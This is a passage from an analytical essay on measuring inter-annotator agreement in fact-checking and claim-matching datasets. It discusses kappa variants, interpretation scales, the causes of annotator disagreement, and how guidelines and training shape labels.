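Researchers often call this the kappa paradox and treat the low scores as a fault in the measure. Artstein and Poesio consider the scores justified, because reliable annotators must be able to tell the labels apart, and when one label is rare, that means agreeing on the rare one. The last column is evidence for their view. If only 1% of pairs match, these annotators' few mistakes on the other 99% would produce wrong "match" labels that far outnumber the correct ones.

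If one annotator gives every item the same label, Cohen's kappa is exactly zero however often the other annotator agrees, because observed and expected agreement are equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports such zeros from checks in which annotators judged nearly all of the software's output correct. It cites the high raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a score whose estimate of chance agreement falls as one label becomes more dominant, as evidence of strong reliability. The labels may well be right, but an annotator who never marks an item incorrect provides no evidence of being able to recognise an incorrect one.

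Positive agreement is the share of one annotator's uses of a label that the other confirms. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa approximately equals this share when a label is rare and disagreements are few, so positive agreement does not solve the problem of rare labels either. Abu Ahmad and colleagues report it because they consider kappa and alpha misleadingly low for rare narratives, but for the narrative that sea level rise is exaggerated, which makes up 1.6% of labels, alpha is 0.795 and positive agreement is 0.797. The two measures diverge for common labels such as "no disinformation", which makes up 71.5% of labels and has an alpha of 0.72 and a positive agreement of 0.92.

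Calculating agreement across all labels together can hide weak agreement on the rare ones. Abu Ahmad and colleagues obtain an alpha of 0.785 when they treat each pairing of a claim and a narrative as a yes-or-no decision, but they note that the frequent "no disinformation" label dominates this figure. When they calculate alpha for each label and weight the results by how common the label is, the average is 0.651.

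The choice of pairs also changes the score, even when the annotators and their judgements stay the same. If Arora and colleagues' searches had returned fewer irrelevant posts, and the dataset had left out 9,000 of the pairs that both annotators rejected, Cohen's kappa would fall from 0.573 to 0.383, while positive agreement would stay at 0.61. Counting claims instead of pairs lowers raw agreement from 92.8% to 80%, as the annotators agreed on whether a claim had any matching post for 272 of the 340 claims. However, Cohen's kappa rises slightly, to 0.585, because chance agreement drops to 52%.

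Kazemi and colleagues sampled mainly pairs with similarity scores in a range centred on 0.825, where 1 means identical, because they expected pairs with very low scores to be obvious non-matches and those with very high scores to be mostly obvious matches. They added 100 random pairs in every language except Tamil. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa because non-matches were much more common than matches. The possible answers were "Very Similar", "Not Very Similar" and not applicable. Kappa ranged from 0.64 for Bengali to 0.91 for Malayalam.

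The Malayalam score corresponds to a raw agreement of 94%, only slightly above Arora and colleagues' 92.8%, although the score itself is far higher than their 0.573. At least two annotators chose "Very Similar" for 7% of the Malayalam pairs. If about 7% of all the individual labels were "Very Similar" and the rest "Not Very Similar", Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.54, below Arora and colleagues' 0.572. Randolph's kappa is higher for the Malayalam pairs, at 0.91 compared with 0.86.

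Converting both datasets to the same score would not make them comparable, because their pairs would still differ in difficulty. To compare two sets of guidelines fairly, annotators need to label the same pairs under each. Without such a comparison, the most useful thing a project can publish is its full table of answers, with an account of how it chose the pairs, since readers can then calculate whichever score they need. James also asks for confidence intervals and an analysis of where annotators disagree.

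### When there is no fixed list of items

All the kappas assume that annotators label the same items. This fails when annotators must first find the items, for example by marking every claim in a news article. In *ClaimPT* (Campos, Sequeira and colleagues, 2026), two annotators did this for 1,308 Portuguese news articles. A sentence that only one of them marked counts as a disagreement. But there is no fixed way to divide an article into passages, so the passages that both left unmarked can't be counted. Expected agreement can't be calculated without that count.

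Campos and colleagues therefore counted two marked passages as the same if their boundaries lay within four characters of each other, and calculated an F1 score, which was 0.50 for claims. F1 normally compares a program's output with the correct answers, but between two annotators it equals positive agreement. They also report a Jaccard index of 34%, which is the number of passages both annotators marked divided by the number at least one marked. Either figure can be calculated from the other.

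When both annotators marked the same claim, they agreed much better on who made it (0.80) and when (0.93) than on what exactly it asserted about its subject (0.44). These scores exclude claims that only one annotator marked, so they do not measure how well the annotators would agree on less obvious claims.

### "Moderate" and "substantial" agreement

Papers often describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch (1977) proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On this scale, agreement is "poor" when kappa is negative, "slight" from 0 to 0.2, "fair" up to 0.4, "moderate" up to 0.6, "substantial" up to 0.8 and "almost perfect" above that.

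Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary". They introduced the divisions as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The example does not establish how much agreement a fact-checking dataset needs.

Artstein and Poesio describe a stricter convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences, where researchers regard scores above 0.8 as good and scores between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions only. Krippendorff, who proposed these limits, later treated 0.8 as the minimum. Artstein and Poesio conclude that choosing an adequate level of agreement is "little more than a black art". Abu Ahmad and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for their verdict labels and call it "substantial", but under the content analysis convention it would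 support only tentative conclusions.

The Landis and Koch terms are even less informative when researchers apply them to a different score. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice that language models give in India, reports PABAK for its translation checks because nearly all the translations were acceptable. It then describes the results as "almost perfect". With two possible answers, any label with a raw agreement of at least 90.5% counts as "almost perfect" under PABAK. Arora and colleagues' 11,900 pairs would go from "moderate" under Cohen's kappa to "almost perfect". The climate narrative that no two annotators ever chose for the same claim would also count as "almost perfect", with a score of 0.99.

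A better test is whether the remaining disagreement could change the result the labels support. Arora and colleagues' two annotators counted 127 and 145 recurring claims, totals that lead to much the same conclusion. The disagreement matters more for the accuracy of their system, because the share of correct matches depends heavily on whether both annotators or only one must judge a match correct.

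### What agreement cannot show

Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating the Annotators*, studied a project in which annotators looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes, while an expert relabeled a sample every week. In weeks when the annotators agreed more with each other, they did not reliably agree more with the expert. The comparison covers only about a dozen weeks and one expert, so it could have missed a modest relationship. But the most common error was overlooking a technique, and two annotators who overlook the same technique are counted as agreeing.

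High agreement may also depend on who the annotators are. According to Artstein and Poesio's summary, Krippendorff requires at least three annotators to show that others could reproduce a set of labels. They must be chosen by stated criteria and work independently, following instructions fixed in advance. Close collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because the written rules are clear. Arora and colleagues' annotators worked independently, but there were only two, and both co-wrote the study. Outsiders relying only on the guidelines might have agreed less.

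Agreement also does not predict how well software will learn from the labels. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which software performed well despite frequent disagreements if they were random, but had difficulty when disagreements were rarer and followed a pattern it could learn. Some of Arora and colleagues' annotators may have been consistently more inclined to say "match", which could be such a pattern.

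Finally, annotators can get a high agreement score on a question that is not useful. A rule that a post matches a checked claim whenever the two share five words would produce almost perfect agreement. It would also match a post that denies the claim and miss one that repeats it in another language. Asking annotators instead whether the fact-check would help a reader would probably lower every score in this section, but the labels would be more useful to a fact-checker.

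## Why annotators disagree about whether a claim is repeated

An agreement score shows how often annotators disagree but not why. To find out, somebody has to go back through the disputed pairs. Arora and colleagues did this for the 48 disagreements in the 186 matches they used to test their system:

| Reason for the disagreement | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the post made or implied a factual claim | 14 | 29% |
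| Reading or attention error | 13 | 27% |
| Subject, time, how much context to consider, background knowledge, or another difference of interpretation | 21 | 44% |

They do not divide the last group any further, and they give only a general account of the 855 disagreements in their larger dataset. Most came from different readings of the original X post and its note, or from different views on how much a note must change a reader's understanding before it applies. The examples below, from other projects, help show what such disagreements look like, although some are software mistakes or pairs that researchers rejected, not recorded disputes between annotators.

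### Opinions and unstated claims

A post that only expresses an opinion does not repeat a checked claim, but posts that express opinions often state facts too. Annotators recruited by Hardalov and colleagues disagreed about a tweet that quotes the commentator Shermichael Singleton on Donald Trump encouraging supporters to vote twice. Singleton thinks Trump sounds "scared as heck" of losing. The tweet was paired with a fact-check of whether Trump told people to vote twice. An annotator who thinks Singleton's opinion is the point of the tweet will reject the pair, while one who focuses on the description of Trump's remarks will accept it.

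The annotators who worked for Kazemi and colleagues disagreed most about when to mark a pair of messages "not applicable". When discussing this, they found that they differed on whether certain messages contained a claim at all. Mostly the same people had earlier judged whether single messages contained a claim, and in all five languages they agreed less on that than on how similar two messages were.

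Judging whether a text repeats a claim is even harder when the text leaves the claim unstated. In Pastor and Oostdijk's *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators decided whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration left out a step of its argument. One writer does not want a Covid vaccine "because some days I would like to have babies". Pastor and Oostdijk fill the gap with the claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Another reader might fill it with a weaker claim, such as that nobody knows how the vaccine affects fertility, and a fact-check on infertility would fit that claim less well.

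Readers may also be unsure how literally to take an implied claim. Another tweet dismisses the vaccine because "vaccines aren't created in 24hrs", which implies that this one was. An annotator could read this as a false claim that the vaccine was created in 24 hours or as an exaggerated way of calling it rushed.

Sometimes a hashtag is the only clue that a post repeats a claim. Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe a post that correctly states that heat from inside Jupiter drives the planet's weather, followed by "#Climate". The hashtag may hint that the Earth's climate also changes naturally. Annotators disagreed on whether to label what the post stated or what its author seemed to intend. The researchers eventually labeled the post as containing no disinformation.

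### Quotation, questions and jokes

A post can contain a fact-checked claim almost word for word without asserting it. Another post in the climate data reports that some people doubt carbon dioxide is the main driver of global warming, then adds that the vast majority of scientists disagree. Abu Ahmad and colleagues decided that the post discussed the narrative but did not spread it. An annotator looking only for the claim would find it, which is why Srba and colleagues ask about an article's stance separately. Pastor and Oostdijk found that readers tended to disagree about tweets that combine reported speech with an evaluation of it.

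Jokes raise the same difficulty. Snopes once examined a rumour that the actor Dick Van Dyke's real name was an obscene pun. One tweet makes the pun in a string of mock-outraged questions. Hardalov and colleagues list it as a wrong match for the Snopes article because, they reason, the user only asks questions and states nothing checkable. But a question can also imply a claim. Another tweet in their data asks, with three question marks, whether Trump had "a great economy and job creation" in his first three years. An annotator could take that as a sincere question, a boast or sarcasm.

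### Partial overlap

Annotators disagreed about the tweet on Trump's economy for a different reason, which Hardalov and colleagues recorded as a partial match. The linked fact-check is about whether more jobs were created in Barack Obama's last three years than in Trump's first three. Its employment figures would help check the tweet's claim about jobs, but not its claim that the economy was great. The comparison would not settle the jobs claim, though, because both presidents could have a good record.

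They also describe a tweet about Fox News viewers as a partial match but list it as incorrect. The tweet cites a report that these viewers are less well informed than people who watch no television news. The fact-check concerns a supposed study that found their IQs to be 20 points below average. Both claims insult the same viewers, but evidence against one would not refute the other. The two examples suggest that "partial match" covered both articles that address part of a claim and articles that address a similar claim.

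### An unnamed person or event

Arora and colleagues' system wrongly matched the post about "that guy" to a note on a celebrity's apology. The language model's generated explanation was that the note gave the reason for his apology, although the post did not identify him.

Human annotators could easily mistake a vague post for a repeat of a claim, because their screen showed the claim and its note beside the candidate posts. Someone who has just read about a celebrity's apology is likely to think of him when a post mentions "that guy". A second annotator may insist that the post itself identify him. The missing name might be in a post that the user was quoting or answering. Arora and colleagues suggest that future systems look there and make no match if the subject remains unclear.

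Gaps like this can also occur without a pronoun. One tweet that divided Hardalov and colleagues' annotators says that Fanta "was created so that the Nazi's could replace Coca-Cola". The fact-check is about whether the Nazis invented Fanta. The tweet doesn't say who created the drink, so the annotators had to decide whether it meant the Nazis or somebody supplying them.

Translation can remove clues to what a claim refers to. Pikuliak and colleagues give the example "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18", which names no country. The original is in Bengali, which suggests Bangladesh, but an annotator who sees only the English version cannot know this. The sentence also gives no year, and schools may well have reopened in January more than once.

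### A change of date or status

Two claims can agree on everything except the time they refer to. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a note about today's temperature does not correct a forecast of 55°C for tomorrow. An annotator might still accept the pair if the original post and the forecast seem to spread the same exaggerated figure, particularly since the note would make a reader more sceptical of that figure.

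A note can also go out of date when courts reach new decisions or governments revise policies and nobody updates it. To judge whether the note applies to a later post, an annotator may need to know what has happened since, so annotators who follow the news differently can give different answers.

### Meaning outside the text

Vykopal and colleagues tried to exclude posts with pictures or videos, but some remained because the link to the picture was missing. One such post, which reads in translation "A message from a month ago at news.cafe", is paired with the claim that a photo of Dutch protests is current. The recorded label is "No", which is reasonable from the text alone. Seeing the picture might reveal that the post is about the same photo, and its author might even be pointing out that the photo is old.

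Annotators can also disagree when a post's meaning depends on a linked page. Hardalov and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a tweet that consists of "Blame Russia again?" and a web address. Their spreadsheet contained the text of the tweets and the title and subtitle of the Snopes article, but not the linked page, which they needed to understand the question. Kazemi and colleagues let annotators answer "Probably" when a message's picture, video or other context was missing, but combined that answer with "Yes" when they calculated agreement.

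### Misreading

In some of the 13 errors that Arora and colleagues found, an annotator had overlooked a relevant clause or keyword. *VERISCORE* (2024), a study of how well evidence supports statements written by language models, found a similar mixture of causes in nine disputed items. One annotator had misread a name. Others involved a difference between "can" in the claim and "could" in the evidence, a long and complicated claim, or evidence that supported the claim only indirectly.

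Annotators who lack background knowledge can seem to have read carelessly. Hardalov and colleagues count a tweet complaining that Obama did nothing about H1N1 as a correct match for a fact-check on his response to swine flu. An annotator who does not know that H1N1 is the swine flu virus may read both carefully and still reject the pair.

Even if better concentration had prevented all 13 errors, the annotators in Arora and colleagues' sample would still have disagreed on 35 of the 186 pairs, or 19%.

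### Two notes and half of the disagreements

Of the 48 disagreements, 24 involved just two Community Notes. Unlike a professional fact-check, which usually restates the claim it examines, a note has at most 280 characters and often depends on the original post to show what it corrects. If two annotators understand a note differently, they may disagree about many posts for the same reason, so the 24 cases could amount to two disagreements, each counted about a dozen times.

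The percentages in the table at the start of this section are therefore an unreliable guide to other notes. The two notes might account for all or none of the 14 disputes over whether a post made a factual claim, so such disputes could have caused anywhere from 0% to 58% of the other 24 disagreements.

The overall agreement of 74.2% may be equally untypical. Arora and colleagues conclude that a small number of particularly ambiguous notes caused much of the disagreement, but they do not report how many of the 186 pairs involved the two notes. If the two notes appeared in 30 pairs, the annotators agreed on only 20% of those and on 85% of the rest. If they appeared in 93 pairs, the annotators agreed on 74% of both those pairs and the rest, and the two notes were no more ambiguous than the others. Two notes out of 811 are unlikely to account for 93 pairs, though a popular claim can produce many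 matches.

Averaging over pairs is still the right way to estimate how often the system attaches a note wrongly, because a note that reaches many posts can do more damage. To learn how often a typical note causes disagreement, researchers would have to calculate agreement for each note and then average the results.

### Errors, unclear rules and different readings

A list of causes does not show who was wrong, or whether anyone was. The tweet about voting twice could have divided annotators in three ways:

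- **Error.** One annotator overlooks the words about voting twice and would change the answer on a second reading.
- **Underspecified rule.** Both annotators notice that the tweet mentions Trump's remarks only in passing, but the guidelines do not say whether a passing mention counts. A new rule would settle the matter.
- **Difference of interpretation.** The guidelines exclude passing mentions. One annotator thinks the tweet mainly spreads the news of Trump's remarks, and the other thinks it mainly passes on an opinion. Both have read it carefully, and they agree on the rule.

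Annotators may disagree about whether a claim is repeated because one of them made an error, because the guidelines are unclear, or because they interpret the post differently. Errors should be corrected, and unclear guidelines should be improved. When annotators interpret the post differently, choosing one label discards information about how people read it.

It is not always clear what a label covers. For example, no two annotators ever chose one particular climate narrative for the same claim. Abu Ahmad and colleagues explain that the annotators who chose it had reacted to a topic, such as aerosols or deforestation, although the claim was accurate. The researchers kept the label in only one case and treat the rest as mistakes. But an annotator who believes that a label covers a whole topic will make the same mistake every time, even after rereading the post.

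Disagreement over another sentence from the same dataset is more likely to be a real difference of interpretation. The sentence says that scientists "are still working on the final numbers" for sea level rise, which could be neutral reporting or a hint that the science is unsettled. Two researchers who reviewed it separately both chose the second reading because of the word "final". Their agreement makes that reading more plausible, but it doesn't make the neutral one a mistake.

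### Telling them apart

Giving annotators the same pairs again a few weeks later, without their earlier answers, can help distinguish oversights from differences in rules or interpretation. Someone who overlooked a word will probably notice it the second time, while someone who applies a different rule or reads the post differently will probably repeat the original answer. Arora and colleagues returned to earlier examples, but only after discussing disagreements and refining the rules, so a changed answer could reflect the discussion, the new rule or a corrected slip.

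Relabelling cannot show whether two annotators disagree because the rule is unclear or because they interpreted the post differently, since each would give the same answer again in either case. They need to write down their reasons. If they describe the post in the same way but draw different conclusions, the rule is probably unclear. If they describe it differently, they have interpreted it differently, unless the text plainly contradicts one of the descriptions.

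*NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reports, recorded experts' verdict labels and reasoning. The experts agreed only moderately. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". A rule setting how many governments must have said so would remove much of that doubt.

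Even when reasons are recorded, a summary can still blur the distinction between errors and defensible disagreements. Fact-checkers for NewsBench reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, either the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. The 60% figure combines experts' errors with cases in which both answers were defensible.

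Asking annotators how sure they are takes less effort than asking for their reasons. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether AI-generated statements follow from their source texts, found lower agreement on claims where at least one annotator reported uncertainty. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found both annotation errors and reasonable differences of interpretation. Reported uncertainty is some evidence against a simple slip, since people who misread a name usually don't notice.

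Two of Hardalov and colleagues' three annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of about 0.9, but each agreed with the third at only 0.65 to 0.70. If ambiguous tweets were the main cause, the disagreements should be spread more evenly among the three. The third annotator probably followed a different standard or was less careful, but may instead have noticed something the others missed. The annotators could add comments to their answers, and these might show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only the four categories of disagreement, not their frequencies.

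In Arora and colleagues' large dataset, Annotator 2 accepted far more pairs than Annotator 1, but in the later sample, Annotator 2 accepted slightly fewer. If the same two people labeled both sets, Annotator 2 was not consistently more lenient. Annotator 1 may have overlooked posts in the first task, which involved picking matches from long lists. But the annotators had discussed hundreds of disagreements by the time they labeled the sample, and that could have brought their standards closer.

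The published breakdown lists 13 of the 48 disagreements as errors but does not separate the other 35 into unclear rules and differences of interpretation. A dispute over whether a post makes a factual claim could come from either. The annotators settled all 48 by discussion, but people can concede without having made a mistake.

Arora and colleagues propose collecting short written reasons, such as a note that the post never identifies "that guy", to train future models. These reasons would also help explain disagreements if annotators wrote them before talking to each other. Only the disputed pairs would need them, so this sample would need 96 short explanations.

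## How guidelines and training change the labels

Researchers can prevent some disagreements by testing their guidelines before the main labelling begins. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) summarise the usual advice in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. The team drafts the rules, and annotators try them independently on a small pilot sample. Everyone discusses the disagreements, and the team rewrites the rules that caused them or retrains the annotators. Once agreement is good enough, the annotators label the main dataset on their own, ideally in batches. The team keeps checking their work, because standards can drift as people get tired, gain practice or receive new rules.

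Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduce text datasets and found that few mention pilots, annotator training or repeated rounds of labelling. Some teams may have taken these steps without reporting them. Klie and colleagues also note that hardly anyone has measured how much these steps help, so most of the evidence comes from projects that happened to publish agreement scores.

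### One codebook in five languages

Kazemi and colleagues asked annotators whether a message contains a claim and how similar the claims in two messages are. They wrote the rules for finding claims after reading English messages and translations of those in other languages, and discussed the rules with two fact-checkers, one a Hindi speaker and one a Malayalam speaker. They started from a definition that practising fact-checkers had published and added examples from their own data. Most annotators came from Indian student societies at universities, and some were independent journalists. Each annotator labeled 100 messages alone. The group then discussed the disagreements, the researchers updated the codebook where necessary, and the annotators went on to label about 1,000 messages per language.

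For the similarity question, the researchers again wrote a codebook with the two fact-checkers and discussed it with the annotators before work began. The question about a hypothetical fact-check, which the researchers had rejected as "unhelpful", requires annotators to imagine an article and decide how much it would cover, and two people can easily imagine different articles. Instructions from the University of Texas at Arlington avoid this problem by showing annotators a published fact-check next to an unchecked political claim and asking how helpful the fact-check is in vetting the claim.

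In early tests of the similarity scale, annotators disagreed most over "Somewhat Dissimilar" and "Very Dissimilar". The researchers added some guidance but did not work further on the problem, because they planned to merge those answers. To calculate the agreement scores, they merged all answers below "Very Similar" into one and kept "not applicable" separate. The scores in this table are Randolph's kappas, and the last column shows the share of pairs on which no similarity rating had a majority before merging.

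| Language | Contains a claim | Similarity, merged answers | Annotators for similarity | No majority before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.30 | 0.64–0.68 | 2–3 | 45% |
| English | 0.60 | 0.69 | 4 | 1% |
| Hindi | 0.59 | 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| Malayalam | 0.63 | 0.91 | 3 | 5% |
| Tamil | 0.63 | 0.85 | 2 | 30% |

The effect of merging is clearest in Tamil, because only two people labeled those pairs. They chose the same similarity rating for 210 of 298 pairs, or 70%. After merging, their kappa was 0.85, which corresponds to agreement on about 90% of pairs. Some of the difference may come from pairs that both marked "not applicable", which the breakdown does not list separately. Merging is reasonable if nobody needs to distinguish between two kinds of dissimilar pair. But it also counts two annotators as agreeing when one thinks a fact-check would partly serve both messages and the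 other thinks it would not serve them at all. Anyone who treats "Somewhat Similar" as a match therefore has no published agreement score to rely on.

The claim question remained hard after the pilot. A Bengali kappa of 0.30 means that two annotators chose the same one of three answers only about 53% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that finding claims is harder than comparing them, and disputes over whether a message contained a claim also caused the most disagreement in the similarity task. Their conclusion is plausible, but the scores exaggerate the gap because most of the pairs were plainly dissimilar, and Randolph's kappa counts agreement on these easy pairs in full.

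The involvement of two fact-checkers in writing the rules may not explain the high Hindi and Malayalam similarity scores, because the same fact-checkers also helped with the claim question, where those languages had no such advantage. Experience did not guarantee agreement either, since two of the English annotators had already completed the Hindi and Malayalam tasks and English still scored only 0.69. The messages differed between languages, so the effect of the codebook cannot be separated from the difficulty of the material. Kazemi and colleagues also give no score for the 100 pilot messages, so it is unclear how much the discussion and revision helped.

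### Sixteen thousand pairs with one label each

Vykopal and colleagues measured agreement before and after labelling their dataset, AMC-16K. It covers 20 languages, and in half of its pairs the post and the checked claim are in different languages. Six members of the research team did the labelling, three men and three women aged 20 to 30, all from European countries and with backgrounds in artificial intelligence and fact-checking. Before starting, all six took a test of whether they understood the guidelines in the same way, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60. Afterwards, the four who had labelled the most pairs took another test and reached 0.62.

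The 0.02 increase moves agreement from "moderate" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but it is not evidence of improvement. The later test left out the two least active annotators, who may have differed most from the rest. The increase is also tiny, and the paper does not report how many pairs either test used. The scores do offer some reassurance that the most active annotators had not begun to disagree more over thousands of pairs.

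Each of the 16,000 pairs has a single label, so the dataset doesn't record any disagreement between annotators. The kappa gives a rough idea of how much there would have been. The final labels mark 16% of the pairs as relevant. If the test pairs had a similar mix and the annotators answered only "Yes" or "No", a kappa of 0.62 implies that two annotators would agree on about 90% of pairs. A second annotator would then have labeled about 1,600 pairs differently and rejected nearly a third of the pairs labeled "Yes".

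### Two rises in agreement

Wührl and Klinger (2021), in *Claim Detection in Biomedical Twitter Posts*, published scores for every round of a pilot. Two annotators decided whether tweets about Covid-19, measles, cystic fibrosis and depression contained a claim, with 20 tweets in each round. They also recorded whether each claim was explicit or implicit. The scores are Cohen's kappas:

| Round | What happened before it | Claim or no claim | Explicit, implicit or no claim |
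|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First draft of the guidelines | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Discussion, no substantial change to the rules | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Narrower definition of a claim | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 4 | No change, more practice | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Final check, 100 tweets | | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Discussing the rules after round 1 hardly changed agreement on whether a tweet contained a claim. Agreement jumped when Wührl and Klinger added the condition that the tweet's author must be trying to argue a point, not merely sharing an opinion, and told annotators to concentrate on the tweet's main conclusion. But each round had only 20 tweets, so the jump reflects only a few of them. If the annotators used both answers about equally often, they went from agreeing on about 13 tweets to about 16. The figures in the other column rise and fall by similar amounts with no obvious explanation. The final check is more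 reliable because it covers 100 tweets, and it suggests that agreement did settle well above its starting point.

The new condition also changed what the labels mean. In one of Wührl and Klinger's examples, a person who is much healthier than two years earlier tweets that "it's all thanks to #Trikafta and determination", referring to a cystic fibrosis drug. Under the revised rules, this tweet contains no claim because its author is not arguing. Another tweet, whose author says that acid "literally cured" years of depression and anxiety, does contain a claim because it disputes someone else's statement that the drug is toxic. The annotators agreed more often partly because they had stopped looking for some statements, like the one about Trikafta, that a fact-checker interested in medical misinformation might want to examine.

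In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for comments on the social network X that correct a misleading post. A comment had to challenge the post and give a specific reason or evidence, so "fake news!" alone did not count. Eight trained students labeled 100 comments and reached a kappa of 0.43. They then met to settle their differences and mainly discussed how to tell a bare denial from one with evidence. The researchers gave them examples of the reasons that Community Notes contributors use, such as outdated information. The students then labeled the full set of 500 comments, and kappa rose to 0.61.

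The 500 appear to include the 100 that the students had just discussed, and people who remember a settled case tend to repeat the agreed answer. If the students agreed perfectly on those 100, an overall score of 0.61 would mean roughly 0.51 on the other 400. The improvement from 0.43 would then be less than half the reported one.

The examples may also have shifted the standard. They came from Community Notes, the system with which Zhang and colleagues compare the comments, and students who have learned what a good note looks like may be more willing to accept a comment that resembles one. This affects the main result, that 99.4% of the misleading posts received a correcting comment before anybody wrote a note, because the figure depends on how much reasoning a comment must contain to count as a correction.

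### Less confusion or a shared opinion

When kappa rises after training, the score alone is not enough to tell whether annotators now understand the question or have learned which answer the researchers prefer.

The purpose of the labels determines whether it is a fault for annotators to learn the researchers' preference. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Prescriptive annotation asks all annotators to apply one view, set out in the guidelines. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views and treats the spread of answers as information. They think neither approach is inherently better, but that a project that does not choose between them gets labels that neither follow a consistent rule nor represent what people think.

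They tested the difference on hate speech by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

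This is much stronger evidence than any of the before-and-after scores, because annotators were randomly assigned to groups and every group labelled the same posts. The detailed guidelines caused the rise in agreement, and they did so without pushing nearly everyone towards one answer. The published figures imply that the rarer answer made up about 17% of labels under the detailed guidelines, against about 20% in the other groups. Giving annotators a short definition worked no better than asking for their personal opinion, and the two groups without detailed guidelines tended to disagree about the same posts.

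That is a concern for claim matching, where the definition can be a single sentence, such as "claims that can be served with one fact-check". The effect may be smaller for claim matching, because readers have stronger feelings about hate speech than about whether two messages make the same claim. None of the projects described here ran a comparable experiment on match labels.

The prescriptive approach fits most uses of match labels better. A fact-checking organisation that replies to users or asks for corrections needs to apply one policy consistently. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the same approach for content moderation. Written guidelines also let outsiders see the policy and object to it. For example, someone who thinks the Trikafta tweet makes a medical claim can point to the rule that excludes it.

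Part of the question Arora and colleagues asked is descriptive, however. Their annotators had to judge whether a note would keep "a reasonable reader" from being misled, and researchers can find out how readers understand a post by asking them. When two authors agree after discussion, they have set a policy about readers without measuring what readers think. A proper survey would be expensive. Röttger and colleagues point out that capturing a representative range of views takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and cite a project that recruited 641 people but covered only 15 examples. A team could still survey readers about a small set of disputed posts and use the results to write the rule.

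The prescriptive approach also has limits. Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement under it as a sign that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, but they accept that no set of rules covers every case and that annotators always fill the gaps with personal judgement. A team can close almost any gap by adding a rule, such as one saying that hints never count as claims. That rule would raise agreement, but the dataset would lose every post that spreads a falsehood by hinting at it.

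A team can test whether its guidelines have removed confusion by having new annotators, who did not attend the discussions, label new pairs using the final version. If the new annotators agree with each other and with the original group, the written rules are producing the agreement. If only the original group agrees, its members probably share an understanding that the guidelines don't state. Wührl and Klinger used the same two annotators for the pilot and the final check, and Zhang and colleagues also kept the same students. Arora and colleagues refined their rules only after both annotators had labeled all 11,900 pairs, so the kappa of 0.573 measures agreement before those changes. Their later score of 0.297 comes from a much harder selection of pairs, so it cannot show whether the new rules helped.

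### What examples teach

Guidelines usually contain examples, and annotators may copy features of an example that have nothing to do with the rule. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) call this instruction bias in *Don't Blame the Annotator*. They studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of them collections of questions written by paid online workers. On average, the most common word pattern in each set of instructions appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of what the workers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", as did about 59% of the workers' questions.

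Parmar and colleagues argue that the task alone does not explain such wording. A dataset about how long events last will contain many questions beginning "How long", but there are other ways to ask, and datasets for similar tasks have different common patterns, each resembling its own instructions. When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns became much less common, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least part of the repetition. The repetition also affects test scores. Smaller models trained on the full datasets scored about 7% lower on questions without the pattern than on questions with it, and larger models about 3% lower.

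A more serious objection to applying this to match labels is that the workers wrote text, whereas annotators choosing between "match" and "no match" have no wording to copy. Parmar and colleagues also list their study's focus on question answering as a limitation. Labelling could still suffer from a related problem if every matching pair in the guidelines names the same politician in both texts, because annotators may start to treat shared names as evidence of a match. They would then agree with each other more, but would wrongly accept pairs that make different claims about the same person.

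Parmar and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. This suits writing tasks, where variety is the aim, but in prescriptive labelling it could leave annotators with different ideas of the rule. A safer adaptation is to give everyone the same contrasting pairs of examples, such as two posts that name the same politician, only one of which repeats the checked claim. Adding more examples may not help, since in several datasets with comparatively many examples, a pattern appeared even more often in workers' responses than in the instructions.

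### Choosing the questions and answers

Some disagreements are easier to prevent by changing the annotation schema than by explaining it at greater length, because each additional answer option gives annotators another boundary to disagree about. In Wührl and Klinger's final check, agreement between annotators was 0.56 on whether tweets contained a claim, but 0.48 when the distinction between explicit and implicit claims also counted. The researchers lost nothing by asking for the distinction, since they could merge the answers afterwards, and they kept detail that a team cannot recover if it asks only for "claim" or "no claim".

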